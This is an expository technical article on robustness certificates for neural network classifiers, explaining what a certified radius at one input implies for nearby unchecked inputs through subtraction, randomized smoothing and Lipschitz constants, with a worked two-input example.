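# What a robustness certificate at one input proves about nearby inputs that were never checked

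## What a certificate says and what is asked of it

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a particular input. The classifier is usually a neural network and the input is often an image, but the definition requires neither. Interest in such proofs grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can flip the label a network assigns to it, a history recounted in *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call an input altered this way an adversarial example.

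Testing cannot rule such inputs out, because it covers only the alterations that somebody thought to try. Many defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed once someone devised a better search. A certificate covers every alteration up to its stated distance, including those nobody has thought of.

But each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verification tools, a typical task consists of a network, one image, one distance and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). A network in use mostly receives inputs that nobody has checked this way. An engineer who certifies ten thousand test images and then ships the network would like to know what those proofs establish about the next image it receives. According to *Mini-Batch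 Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), designers would typically like to understand all the relevant neighbourhoods, not just one, but most verifiers check them one at a time.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, such as the 784 pixel values of a 28 by 28 greyscale image, and computes a score for each class. Its label, f(x), is the class with the highest score. The margin at x is that score minus the highest score of any other class, so a margin of zero means a tie. The inputs where the leading classes tie form the decision boundary, the surface at which the label changes.

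Measuring the distance between two inputs requires a choice of norm. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ∞ norm gives the largest change in any single coordinate, such as one pixel of an image. All the inputs within a stated distance of a centre form a norm ball. With two coordinates, the ball is a disc in ℓ2 and a square in ℓ∞.

A classifier is locally robust at x with radius ε if

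f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The exact radius at x is the distance to the nearest input with a different label:

r\*(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

(The infimum, "inf", is the greatest lower bound of the distances. It equals the minimum when there is one and is still defined when no nearest input exists.) A certified radius is any r for which somebody has proved local robustness, and it never exceeds r\*. A certified radius of 0.2 is compatible with an exact radius of 0.21 or of 20, so a small certificate may reflect a fragile network or merely a weak method of proof.

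A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs and two classes, A and B, and the score of A minus the score of B is

m(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2),

where ReLU(t) = max(0, t) is the most common building block of modern networks. The label is A where m is positive and B elsewhere, and distances are in ℓ2. At the origin m = 1. The boundary runs along the line x1 + x2 = 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 0), then continues to the left along x2 = 1 and downwards along x1 = 1. Its nearest point to the origin is (0.5, 0.5), so the exact radius there is √0.5, or about 0.707. Every disc around the origin with a smaller radius contains class A only. A disc of exactly that radius touches the boundary at one point, where the tie goes to B.

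The exact radius depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ it is 0.5 at the origin, because a square of that half-width centered there has a corner at (0.5, 0.5). A radius quoted without its norm therefore doesn't specify which inputs it covers.

A large margin does not show that an input is far from the decision boundary, because margins are measured in units of score. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The other network, designed to limit how fast its scores can change, had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, so fooling it would take a larger change than fooling the ResNet-56.

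### Three sources of a certificate

A complete verifier takes a network, an input and one chosen ε. Given enough time, it returns either a proof that the whole ball has one label or a counterexample, a point in the ball with a different label. For the origin of the running example, it returns a proof at ε = 0.6. At ε = 0.8 it might return the counterexample (0.55, 0.55), which lies at distance 0.78 and has m = −0.1. The proof at 0.6 does not show that 0.7 would have succeeded too. Anyone who wants the exact radius has to run the verifier repeatedly, each time halving the gap between the largest ε that passed and the smallest that failed.

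Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so with every known method the running time can become impractically long as the network grows. Small cases have been solvable for years. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) settled every test sample for one classifier of handwritten digits at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, with a counterexample for 4.38% of them and a certificate for the rest. Verifiers still run out of time on harder cases. Ladner and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on six image classifiers with 10,000 test images each and 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 questions unanswered, including 14.33% of those for the worst network. Finding an exact radius takes even longer, since it requires a series of questions. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*,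 Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to find the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 images of digits. Their improved method finished 185 of them within the time limit, against 160 for the baseline.

An incomplete verifier answers the same question faster, but it can only answer yes or unknown. Most such tools compute bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true scores and check whether those bounds alone are enough to answer yes. The version that needs the least computation, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), tracks a separate interval for each quantity in the network. On the running example, with a disc of radius 0.4 around the origin, each input lies between −0.4 and 0.4 and each ReLU lies between 0 and 0.4, so m is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the answer is yes. With radius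 0.6, the same arithmetic gives only m ≥ −0.2, so the answer is unknown, although the disc is safe. This happens because the intervals cover the whole square around the disc, and a corner of that square crosses the boundary. As Li, Xie and Li note in *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, a failure to certify can mean that the input is not robust or that the method is too loose to show that it is.

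The third source is a Lipschitz bound, a number L that limits how fast a network's scores can change per unit of distance. The method doesn't require anyone to choose an ε. It returns a radius equal to the margin divided by L, up to a constant that depends on the norm. Once L is known, certifying x takes only one forward pass (one ordinary run of the network), which classifying x requires anyway. Computing L takes much more work, but the same L serves for every later input. A large overestimate of L gives a tiny radius, and simple estimates for ordinary networks tend to be far too high.

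(A further technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote. Its certificates hold with a stated high probability, not with certainty, and they apply to the voting classifier, not to the original network.)

These methods are useful only if they are sound, meaning they never certify an input as robust when it is not. Soundness is proved for an algorithm, but the program that implements it can still be unsound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found bugs of this kind in a published Lipschitz certifier. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next, which left its behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then computed Lipschitz constants that were far too small. It reported 98.42% of the 10,000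 test images as correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58, but the researchers produced adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of those images.

Complete verifiers also have bugs, so relying on a certificate means relying on the software that produced it. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the thirteen tools on the main track of the 2026 competition had at least one result that was incorrect or lacked its counterexample. The winner had one such result, and an early prototype had 955. Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the network runs in finite precision, so an input very close to the boundary can fall on different sides in the two calculations.

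### Stable does not mean correct

Local robustness is defined without reference to the correct label. If a network mistakes a lorry for a car, a certificate at that image proves that it makes the same mistake throughout the ball. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) gives the extreme case of a function that returns the same label for every input, which passes any certification but may be useless. A certificate also does not show that an input is untampered. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position* that an adversarial example can have its own certificate, and the radius then measures how far the input is from leaving the wrong class.

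Definitions differ on whether the network's label must be correct, so a reader judging a claim should check which definition it uses. Li and colleagues include the true label in theirs, so an input can have a certificate only if the network classifies it correctly. Others certify whatever label the network gives. Certified accuracy, the usual summary figure, is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a chosen radius. One of the six networks in the timing trial above classifies 83.54% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its certified accuracy is 66.04% at an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

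Even when the network classifies the centre correctly, a certificate does not prove that it classifies the neighbours correctly, because the true label can change inside the ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues showed this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They studied a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Within that distance, they altered images so that people would see a different digit. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an automated procedure and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were still valid, because the network had kept its label even though the correct label had changed. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis, uses "constant-in-the-ball" for a label that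 stays the same and "exact-in-the-ball" for a label that stays correct. The certificates discussed here are of the constant kind.

### Three questions about an unchecked input

Suppose an input x has a certificate with radius r, and y is an uncertified input at distance d from x. We might want to know three different things about y or its surroundings, and they are easy to confuse.

If d is at most r, the proof covers y, so y gets the same label as x. If d is larger than r, the certificate doesn't determine whether the labels match. In the running example, with a certified radius of 0.7 at the origin, the points (−1, 0) and (0.8, 0.8) both lie outside the disc, and the network puts the first in class A (m = 1) and the second in class B (m = −0.6). Anyone who already has y can run the network to get its label, so the guarantee is useful mainly for inputs that have not arrived yet.

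Requiring y to have a robust ball of its own, so that an attacker who starts from y instead of x also fails, is a stronger demand. Sharing x's label does not guarantee it. For example, the point (0.49, 0.49) is 0.693 from the origin, inside the certified disc, so its label is certainly A, but its margin is 0.02 and the boundary is only 0.014 away. The certificate does not cover (−1, 0), but that point has an exact radius of 1, which is larger than the origin's.

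Finally, one can ask whether a whole region is safe, not just the area around a tested point. In the running example, m equals 1 wherever both inputs are zero or negative, so that quarter of the plane belongs to class A. No finite set of certified discs can cover it, so a proof has to deal with the region directly.

A region claim cannot promise a robust ball of some fixed radius around every possible input. Tobler and colleagues write, "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere." A classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary somewhere, and for any ε, some inputs on opposite sides of it are less than ε apart. Certificates at chosen inputs avoid this problem because they don't cover the rest of the space, which is why Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, call them only "partial assurance". Claims about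 all pairs of nearby inputs need an exception near the boundary, where the classifier must be free to abstain or report low confidence.

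## Subtracting the distance from the certified radius

Suppose an input x has a certificate with radius r, and y lies at a distance d < r from x. Then y has the same label as x, and so does every input within r − d of y. We call r − d the transferred radius. Computing it takes one subtraction and no access to the network.

The proof is short. Let z be any input within r − d of y. By the triangle inequality, going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly, so

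‖z − x‖ ≤ ‖z − y‖ + ‖y − x‖ ≤ (r − d) + d = r.

So z lies in the ball around x, where the certificate already fixes the label. The same holds for every such z, which means that the small ball around y sits entirely inside the large one around x. (Some certificates cover only inputs strictly closer than r. The transferred claim then covers inputs strictly closer to y than r − d.)

The argument works for any network design and any sound certificate, whether the certificate comes from a complete verifier, interval bounds or a Lipschitz constant. If the certificate at x is wrong, the claim about y may be wrong too, and subtracting the distance won't reveal the error.

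### How much the subtraction gives away

Similar reasoning limits how fast the exact radius can change. Suppose x and y share a label. An input with a different label at distance s from x is at most s + d from y, so r\*(y) is at most r\*(x) + d. Swapping x and y gives the bound in the other direction, and together

r\*(x) − d ≤ r\*(y) ≤ r\*(x) + d.

The bounds also hold when x and y have different labels, because the inputs are a distance d apart and so neither exact radius can exceed d. Knowing the exact radius at x therefore gives both a lower and an upper limit on the robustness of y, while a certified radius gives only the lower limit.

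In the running example, the strongest possible certificate at the origin covers every point less than 0.707 away. The table shows what this certificate implies for four other points, all in class A.

| Point y | Distance d | Transferred radius | Exact radius | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 | 1.061 |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.354 | 0.354 | 1.061 | 1.061 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.207 | 1.0 | 1.207 |
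| (−1, 0) | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | 1.707 |

At (0.25, 0.25) the transferred radius equals the exact one, so no rule that uses only r and d can guarantee a larger radius in general. The point (−0.25, −0.25) is just as far from the origin but three times as robust, because it lies directly away from the nearest part of the boundary. The rule recovers about a fifth of the exact radius at (−0.5, 0) and certifies nothing at (−1, 0).

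The rule is pessimistic because it assumes that the whole step from x to y led straight towards the boundary. A small step can nearly always reduce the distance by its full length, because, as Brau and colleagues note, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary has a gradient of length exactly 1 almost everywhere. Steps in most other directions reduce it far less. Near a flat stretch of boundary, only the part of the step that points towards the boundary matters, and for a random direction among 784 pixels that part is typically about 1/28 of the step's length. A random step of length 0.3 would then change the exact radius by about 0.01, while the rule subtracts 0.3. The full subtraction is appropriate when an attacker picks the worst direction, but it usually overstates the loss when y differs from x by accident. Running the network on y often gives a larger certified radius, calculated from the margin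 there.

Any slack in the certificate at x adds to the loss. In the previous section, interval arithmetic certified the origin at a radius of 0.4. That certificate gives (0.25, 0.25) a transferred radius of only 0.046, although the exact radius at that point is 0.354. The slack can be much larger when the input has many dimensions. In *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, Leino (2023) finds that near a corner where k flat pieces of the boundary meet at right angles, a Lipschitz method may fail to certify a radius ε at inputs up to √k times ε from the boundary.

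When several certified inputs lie near y, each one gives a transferred radius, and the largest is valid. The union of the certified balls may contain a larger ball around y than any one of them does. Suppose discs of radius 1 around (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) are both certified. They overlap, so they must have the same label. Each gives the origin a transferred radius of 0.5, but their union contains a disc of radius 0.866 around the origin.

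### Mixing norms

The rule holds in every norm, but r and d must be measured in the same one. Suppose a 28 by 28 image has an ℓ2 certificate with radius 0.5, and y is the same image with each of its 784 pixels 0.02 brighter. The ℓ2 distance between them is 0.02 × √784 = 0.56, so y is outside the ball and the certificate does not cover it. Subtracting the ℓ∞ distance, 0.02, would wrongly give y a remaining radius of 0.48.

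For a difference v between two inputs with n coordinates,

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n ‖v‖∞.

An ℓ∞ certificate with radius r also holds in ℓ2 with radius r, while an ℓ2 certificate with radius r holds in ℓ∞ only with radius r/√n. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the second conversion on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates, to turn an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 into an ℓ∞ radius of about 2/255. The conversion discards most of the ℓ2 ball, but the certified accuracy of 68.2% was still higher than the best earlier result in the paper's comparison, 63.8%.

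It is better to subtract the distance before converting the radius to another norm. Suppose y differs from the 28 by 28 image in a single pixel, by 0.3. Its ℓ2 distance is 0.3, and subtracting that from the certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 leaves 0.2, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.007. Converting first would give an ℓ∞ radius of 0.018, far less than the ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, so no certified radius would remain.

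The distance and the certified radius must also use the same pixel scale, since some software counts brightness from 0 to 255 and some from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

### Two certificates with different labels

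*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if two inputs have different labels and are both certified at radius ε, they lie more than 2ε apart. If the distance were 2ε or less, their midpoint would lie within ε of both inputs, and the classifier would have to give it both labels.

The same argument works for unequal radii r₁ and r₂. If the distance were r₁ + r₂ or less, some point on the line between the two inputs would lie in both balls. The subtraction rule alone shows only that neither input lies in the other's ball. In the running example, the origin is in class A and (1, 1) is in class B, each with an exact radius of 0.707. The two points are 1.414 apart, so their discs just touch at (0.5, 0.5).

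A short program can therefore test a file of certificates without loading the network. It compares the distance between each pair of inputs with different labels to the sum of their radii. If the distance is smaller than the sum, at least one of the certificates is wrong, or the two use different norms or describe different classifiers. Passing the test is weak evidence that the certificates are right, because badly inflated radii also pass if inputs with different labels are far apart.

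### One fixed function

The subtraction rule assumes that a single fixed function labels x, y and z, so z has the same label whether it is treated as a neighbour of x or of y. If an engineer retrains the network after certifying x, the certificate still holds for the old network but proves nothing about the new one. It also proves nothing about a copy with rounded weights that runs on a phone, or about a system that has since adjusted itself to the inputs it receives.

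Standard randomised smoothing satisfies the premise even though it adds random noise to every input. Cohen and colleagues start from any base classifier and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give to the noisy input. The noise is random, but the probability of each class at a given x is fixed, so g is a fixed function of x when σ is the same everywhere.

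Suppose the base classifier returns class A with probability p_A and each other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For two classes this simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A neighbour at distance 0.4 then has a transferred radius of about 0.76.

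Smoothing also guarantees a minimum radius for a fresh certificate at that neighbour. Salman and colleagues prove that the transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p_A) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. Over a distance of 0.4 it can fall by at most 0.8, from 2.33 to 1.53, so p_A at the neighbour is at least 0.94. A fresh certificate computed from the true probabilities there would have a radius of at least 0.76, no smaller than that of the transferred one. Some other methods lack this guarantee and may return "unknown" at y even when the certificate at x covers y.

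The vote at x alone cannot justify a larger transferred radius. Cohen and colleagues show that, for any larger radius, some base classifier would produce the same vote but make the claim false. With two classes, the worst case is a flat boundary at distance R from x, perpendicular to the line from x to y. The exact radius at y is then R − d.

### What sampling does to the claim

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues use a lower bound estimated from 100,000 noisy copies of x. The resulting certificate is wrong with probability at most α, which they set at 0.001. Transferring the certificate to neighbours of x adds no further risk, because if it is right about the ball around x, then every claim it implies about neighbours inside the ball is also right, however many neighbours there are.

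The risk grows with the number of certified inputs. Among 10,000 certificates with α = 0.001, up to ten could be wrong on average, and the claims transferred from those ten would be unreliable. Running each one with α = 0.0000001 is enough to be 99.9% confident that all 10,000 hold. This reduces the radius only slightly. In the most favourable case, where all 100,000 copies get the same class, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of about 3.8σ at the original α and 3.6σ at the stricter one.

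The label a user sees at y is also an estimate, because a deployed system takes a vote over a limited number of noisy copies and abstains if the result is too close. If the transferred radius at y is only 0.05, with σ = 0.5 and two classes, the guarantee still holds for g, but p_A at y could be as low as 0.54. A vote over 100 copies would then almost always end in an abstention. An attacker can exploit this by choosing inputs just inside the certified ball. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large dataset with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues found that the system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. The transferred certificate therefore guarantees that the deployed system will return class A or abstain, with a total chance of error of at most 2α, with α from the certificate and α from the vote.

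### Noise chosen separately for each input

Using the same σ for every input is a compromise, because a large σ blurs the boundary and can mislabel inputs near it, while a small σ limits the radius of inputs far from any boundary. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) instead searches for the σ that gives each input the largest radius. This raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8%, without retraining the base network.

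But the usual formula no longer gives a valid certificate for this system, because the radius at x applies to a classifier that uses x's value of σ everywhere, while the system labels y using a value chosen for y. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that an input within that radius of x could get a different label.

In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) construct a case where this happens. Their base classifier gives class 1 inside the unit disc around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. At the point (50, 0), almost all the noisy copies get class 0 whatever σ is, so the search keeps increasing σ to enlarge the radius. With σ = 20, the formula already gives a radius of about 77, so the certified ball includes the origin. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to smaller values and returns class 1.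 The certificate is correct for a classifier that uses σ = 20 everywhere, which would return class 0 at the origin, but the search uses a much smaller σ there.

Súkeník and colleagues concede that this example is extreme, but they also show that small differences in σ are enough to prevent certification when inputs have many coordinates. If p_A is 0.99 at x and σ at y is below a certain fraction of σ at x, the vote at x cannot certify the label at y, however close x and y are. That fraction is 0.924 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.961 for CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for ImageNet.

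This is because high-dimensional noise falls almost entirely within a thin shell. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, nearly every noisy copy is about 27.7 from the original, give or take 0.35. Lowering σ by 5%, to 0.475, moves the shell to about 26.3, where it hardly overlaps the first. A base classifier could return A on one shell and B on the other, so one may learn very little about the vote at one noise level from the vote at another.

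The noise level σ can still vary between inputs if it changes slowly and follows a fixed formula. Súkeník and colleagues require that the logarithm of σ change by no more than k per unit of distance. They certify a radius only if A would win at every distance within it under the least favourable σ this limit allows. In their design, σ depends on the average distance from an input to its 20 nearest training images. Since the same formula applies to every input, the smoothed classifier is again a single fixed function, and the subtraction rule applies to the corrected radii.

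The limit leaves σ little room to adapt. The experiments used k = 0.01 and 0.02, and at 0.01, two images 10 apart can differ in σ by at most about 10.5%. For a given σ and vote at x, the corrected radius also never exceeds the one that constant noise would give. The method beat constant noise at base σ levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but generally did worse at 0.5, and numerical problems prevented its use on ImageNet. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey, concludes that the approach does not notably improve certified accuracy over ordinary smoothing.

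### Storing earlier answers

Alfarra and colleagues keep their freely chosen noise levels and restore the guarantee by adding a memory. The system stores each processed input with its label and certified ball, and compares each new input with the stored ones. If two balls overlap but the labels agree, it stores the new ball unchanged. If the new input lies inside an old ball with a different label, the system gives it the old label and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the old one, so its radius is at most r − d. If the new input lies outside the old ball but the balls overlap and the labels differ, the system shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap. The memory thus enforces the subtraction rule and the separation between labels, both of which a fixed function would satisfy automatically.

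In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Alfarra and colleagues never found two overlapping balls with different labels, so the memory never had to change an answer. They suggest that the images lie very far apart compared with the certified radii. This means the experiments did not test the interiors of the balls, where the guarantee matters.

Súkeník and colleagues raise several objections to the repair. An input's label can depend on which inputs came before it, so an attacker might gain by controlling the order. The memory also grows with every input, which is a burden for something like a self-driving car. Devices have to share the memory, because otherwise one phone could certify a ball around x while another gives a different label to an input inside it. Alfarra and colleagues accept that the method depends on order in principle and that its memory use grows with the number of inputs.

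The most serious objection is that the smoothing formula no longer justifies the radii, because any number could serve as the radius once the memory enforces the guarantee. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that assigning a radius of 4 or 5 to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, without analyzing the network, would probably cause no conflicts. Alfarra and colleagues argue that arbitrary radii would work badly, because large balls would capture later inputs and mislabel them. That would happen in a system that received enough inputs for the balls to collide, but it would hardly happen on the benchmarks they used, where arbitrary radii would score very well.

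## Certifying the neighbour afresh with a stored Lipschitz constant

The transferred radius depends only on r and d. Anyone who can run the network on y can also compute a new certificate at y from the network's scores and a stored Lipschitz constant, without running a verifier.

### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the network puts x in class A. For any input z, let m(z) be the score of A minus the highest score of any other class, so that m is positive where the network answers A and negative where another class wins. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of m if, for every pair of inputs x and z,

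|m(x) − m(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖.

Going from x to z can then lower the margin by at most L‖x − z‖. The margin stays positive, and the label stays A, at every z closer to x than

r = m(x)/L.

In the running example, m falls fastest where both inputs are positive and increase together. There it drops by √2 per unit of ℓ2 distance, so L = √2 and the radius at the origin is 1/√2, or 0.707. In ℓ∞ the steepest drop is 2 per unit, which gives a radius of 0.5. Both radii happen to be exact at the origin, but at many other points the formula gives a radius smaller than the exact one.

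With more than two classes, Leino and colleagues tighten the bound by giving each pair of classes its own Lipschitz constant. The certified radius is the smallest ratio of score gap to constant among the rival classes. Suppose there are two rivals, one trailing by 1.5 with a constant of 5 and the other trailing by 1 with a constant of 2. Their ratios are 0.3 and 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.3, set by the first rival even though its score gap is larger.

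Many networks come with a constant for the whole list of scores, F(x), instead of the margin. In that case ‖F(x) − F(z)‖ ≤ L‖x − z‖, with the same norm on both sides, and the formula needs an extra factor because the leading score can fall while a rival rises. In ℓ2, a change of length 1 in the list of scores can lower the leader by 0.707 and raise the rival by 0.707, which narrows the gap by √2. In ℓ∞ each score can move by the full 1, which narrows the gap by 2. The radius is therefore

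r = m(x)/(√2 L) in ℓ2, and r = m(x)/(2L) in ℓ∞.

Brau and colleagues give the general divisor for an ℓp norm as L times 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) states the same rule in another form. Omitting the factor 2^(1/q) overstates an ℓ2 radius by 41% and doubles an ℓ∞ radius.

The formula also explains why the ResNet-56 in the first section was easier to fool despite its large margin. Its margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so any valid Lipschitz constant for that margin is at least 146. The other network has L = 1 for its list of scores, so a margin of only 0.34 was enough for its certified radius.

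### What one forward pass at y adds

Before anyone runs the network on y, the Lipschitz condition shows only that m(y) ≥ m(x) − Ld. Dividing by L gives

m(y)/L ≥ m(x)/L − d = r − d,

which is exactly the transferred radius that the triangle inequality already gave. Knowing L adds nothing at this stage.

One forward pass at y computes the actual margin m(y), which replaces the worst-case bound and gives a fresh certificate of radius m(y)/L. The margin can change by at most Ld, so this radius always lies between r − d and r + d. The table gives the results for the four neighbours of the origin from the previous section.

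| Point y | Transferred radius | Fresh radius, m(y)/√2 | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.354 | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | 0.354 | 0.707 | 1.061 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.207 | 0.707 | 1.0 |
| (−1, 0) | none | 0.707 | 1.0 |

The step from the origin to (0.25, 0.25) leads straight towards the boundary, so a new forward pass there gives no larger radius than subtracting the distance from the original radius. The other three steps leave the margin at 1, so the radius stays at 0.707 instead of shrinking with distance. The point (−1, 0) gets a certificate even though it lies outside the disc around the origin.

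A fresh certificate doesn't use x, so y can be any distance from x. Once the scores at y are known, the certificate can be computed without y as well. Tobler and colleagues built a certifier that takes only a list of scores, the stored constants and a radius. An auditor with a log of past scores could use it to certify every logged answer without seeing the inputs.

The fresh radius can still be smaller than the transferred one if the certificate at x came from a stronger method. For example, a complete verifier could certify a radius of 1.06 at (−0.25, −0.25). The neighbour (−0.25, −0.15), at distance 0.1, then has a transferred radius of 0.96 and a fresh Lipschitz radius of 0.707. Both radii are valid, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

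### A constant that is never too small

The certificate is sound only if L is at least the true constant. Engineers usually compute an upper bound on the true constant by multiplying one bound per layer. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W can lengthen the difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest stretching factor, and ReLU never lengthens a difference. For the gap between two classes, Tobler and colleagues multiply the norms of all layers before the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the final matrix. In the running example, the hidden layer has norm 1 and the final row is (−1, −1), with length √2, so the product is √2, which equals the true constant.

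The product of the layers' norms is often far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they have a true constant of 1, but each has norm 2, so the product is 4. With ten such pairs in sequence, the true constant is still 1, but the product is over a million.

Training against the product reduces this waste. The steepest slopes that Leino and colleagues found in their trained networks give a lower limit on the true constant. This limit was 83% of the product on MNIST, about 70% on CIFAR-10 and 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They estimate that using this limit on CIFAR-10 would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to 64%, but a certificate based on it would not be sound.

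Power iteration, the common way to compute each spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm each time. It then bounds the last matrix's spectral norm by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and takes one square root for each squaring. For the 2 by 2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, the bounds after zero, one, two and three squarings are 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and 1.04.

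Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration in their certifier, which they wrote in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The program computes the Lipschitz constants once, in exact fractions, and reuses them for every list of scores. Dafny checks a proof that whenever the code certifies a list of scores at ε, every input that produces those scores is robust at ε, provided the network also computes exactly. This rules out the rescaled-weights fault described in the first section and two other faults that they found in the same earlier certifier. The earlier certifier accepted any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. It also rounded the constants of networks with very small weights down to zero.

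Running the iteration in exact fractions takes tens of hours for the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network, according to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray instead runs it in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proved bound on the rounding error, which cuts the time for the whole network to 19.5 seconds. Certifying an input then takes a few milliseconds.

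### Constants that hold only near x

A global constant has to allow for the steepest part of the input space, even if that part is far from y. A local constant K bounds the slope only in a stated region, such as the ball of radius R around x. It can serve at a neighbour y inside that ball, where it certifies the radius

min(m(y)/K, R − d).

The second term is there because K is proven to hold only inside the ball around x. Every z within R − d of y is inside that ball, so the Lipschitz argument applies to the pair y and z.

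In the running example, take x = (−1.5, 0.5) and R = 1.5. The disc contains no point with a positive first coordinate, so m depends only on the second coordinate there and K = 1. The margin at x is 0.5, which gives a certified radius of 0.5. The point y = (−1.5, 0) is 0.5 away from x, so its transferred radius is zero. The local constant gives y a radius of min(1/1, 1.5 − 0.5) = 1, which is the exact radius there, while the global constant gives 0.707.

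This gain depends on K being valid well beyond the certified radius at x. Leino and colleagues define the local constant on the ball of radius ε that the certificate is meant to cover, so R = ε. Reusing that constant at y can then certify a radius of at most ε − d, which the subtraction rule already gives. A local constant intended for reuse at neighbours should therefore be computed on a larger ball, though that ball may include steeper parts of the function.

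A neighbour outside the ball requires a new K. Leino and colleagues note that computing it takes time for every new input and memory for every input in a batch, while using a global constant adds almost no time or memory to classification.

Local constants can be much smaller than the global bound. In the same networks, the steepest slopes that Leino and colleagues found near test inputs averaged between 6% and 35% of the global bound. Those slopes came from a search, so the true local constants may be somewhat larger. Murray's results for a CIFAR-10 network also suggest a loose global bound. The global constant certified 46.1% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, and attacks found adversarial examples for at least 33.4%, leaving at most 20.5% with neither a certificate nor a known counterexample.

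### Whether a global constant has to certify less

Leino and colleagues prove that the gap between local and global constants comes from the particular network, not the method. For any two-class network and any finite set S of inputs, each certified at radius ε with a local constant, there is another function g that gives every input in S the same label as the network does and certifies all of them at ε with one global constant.

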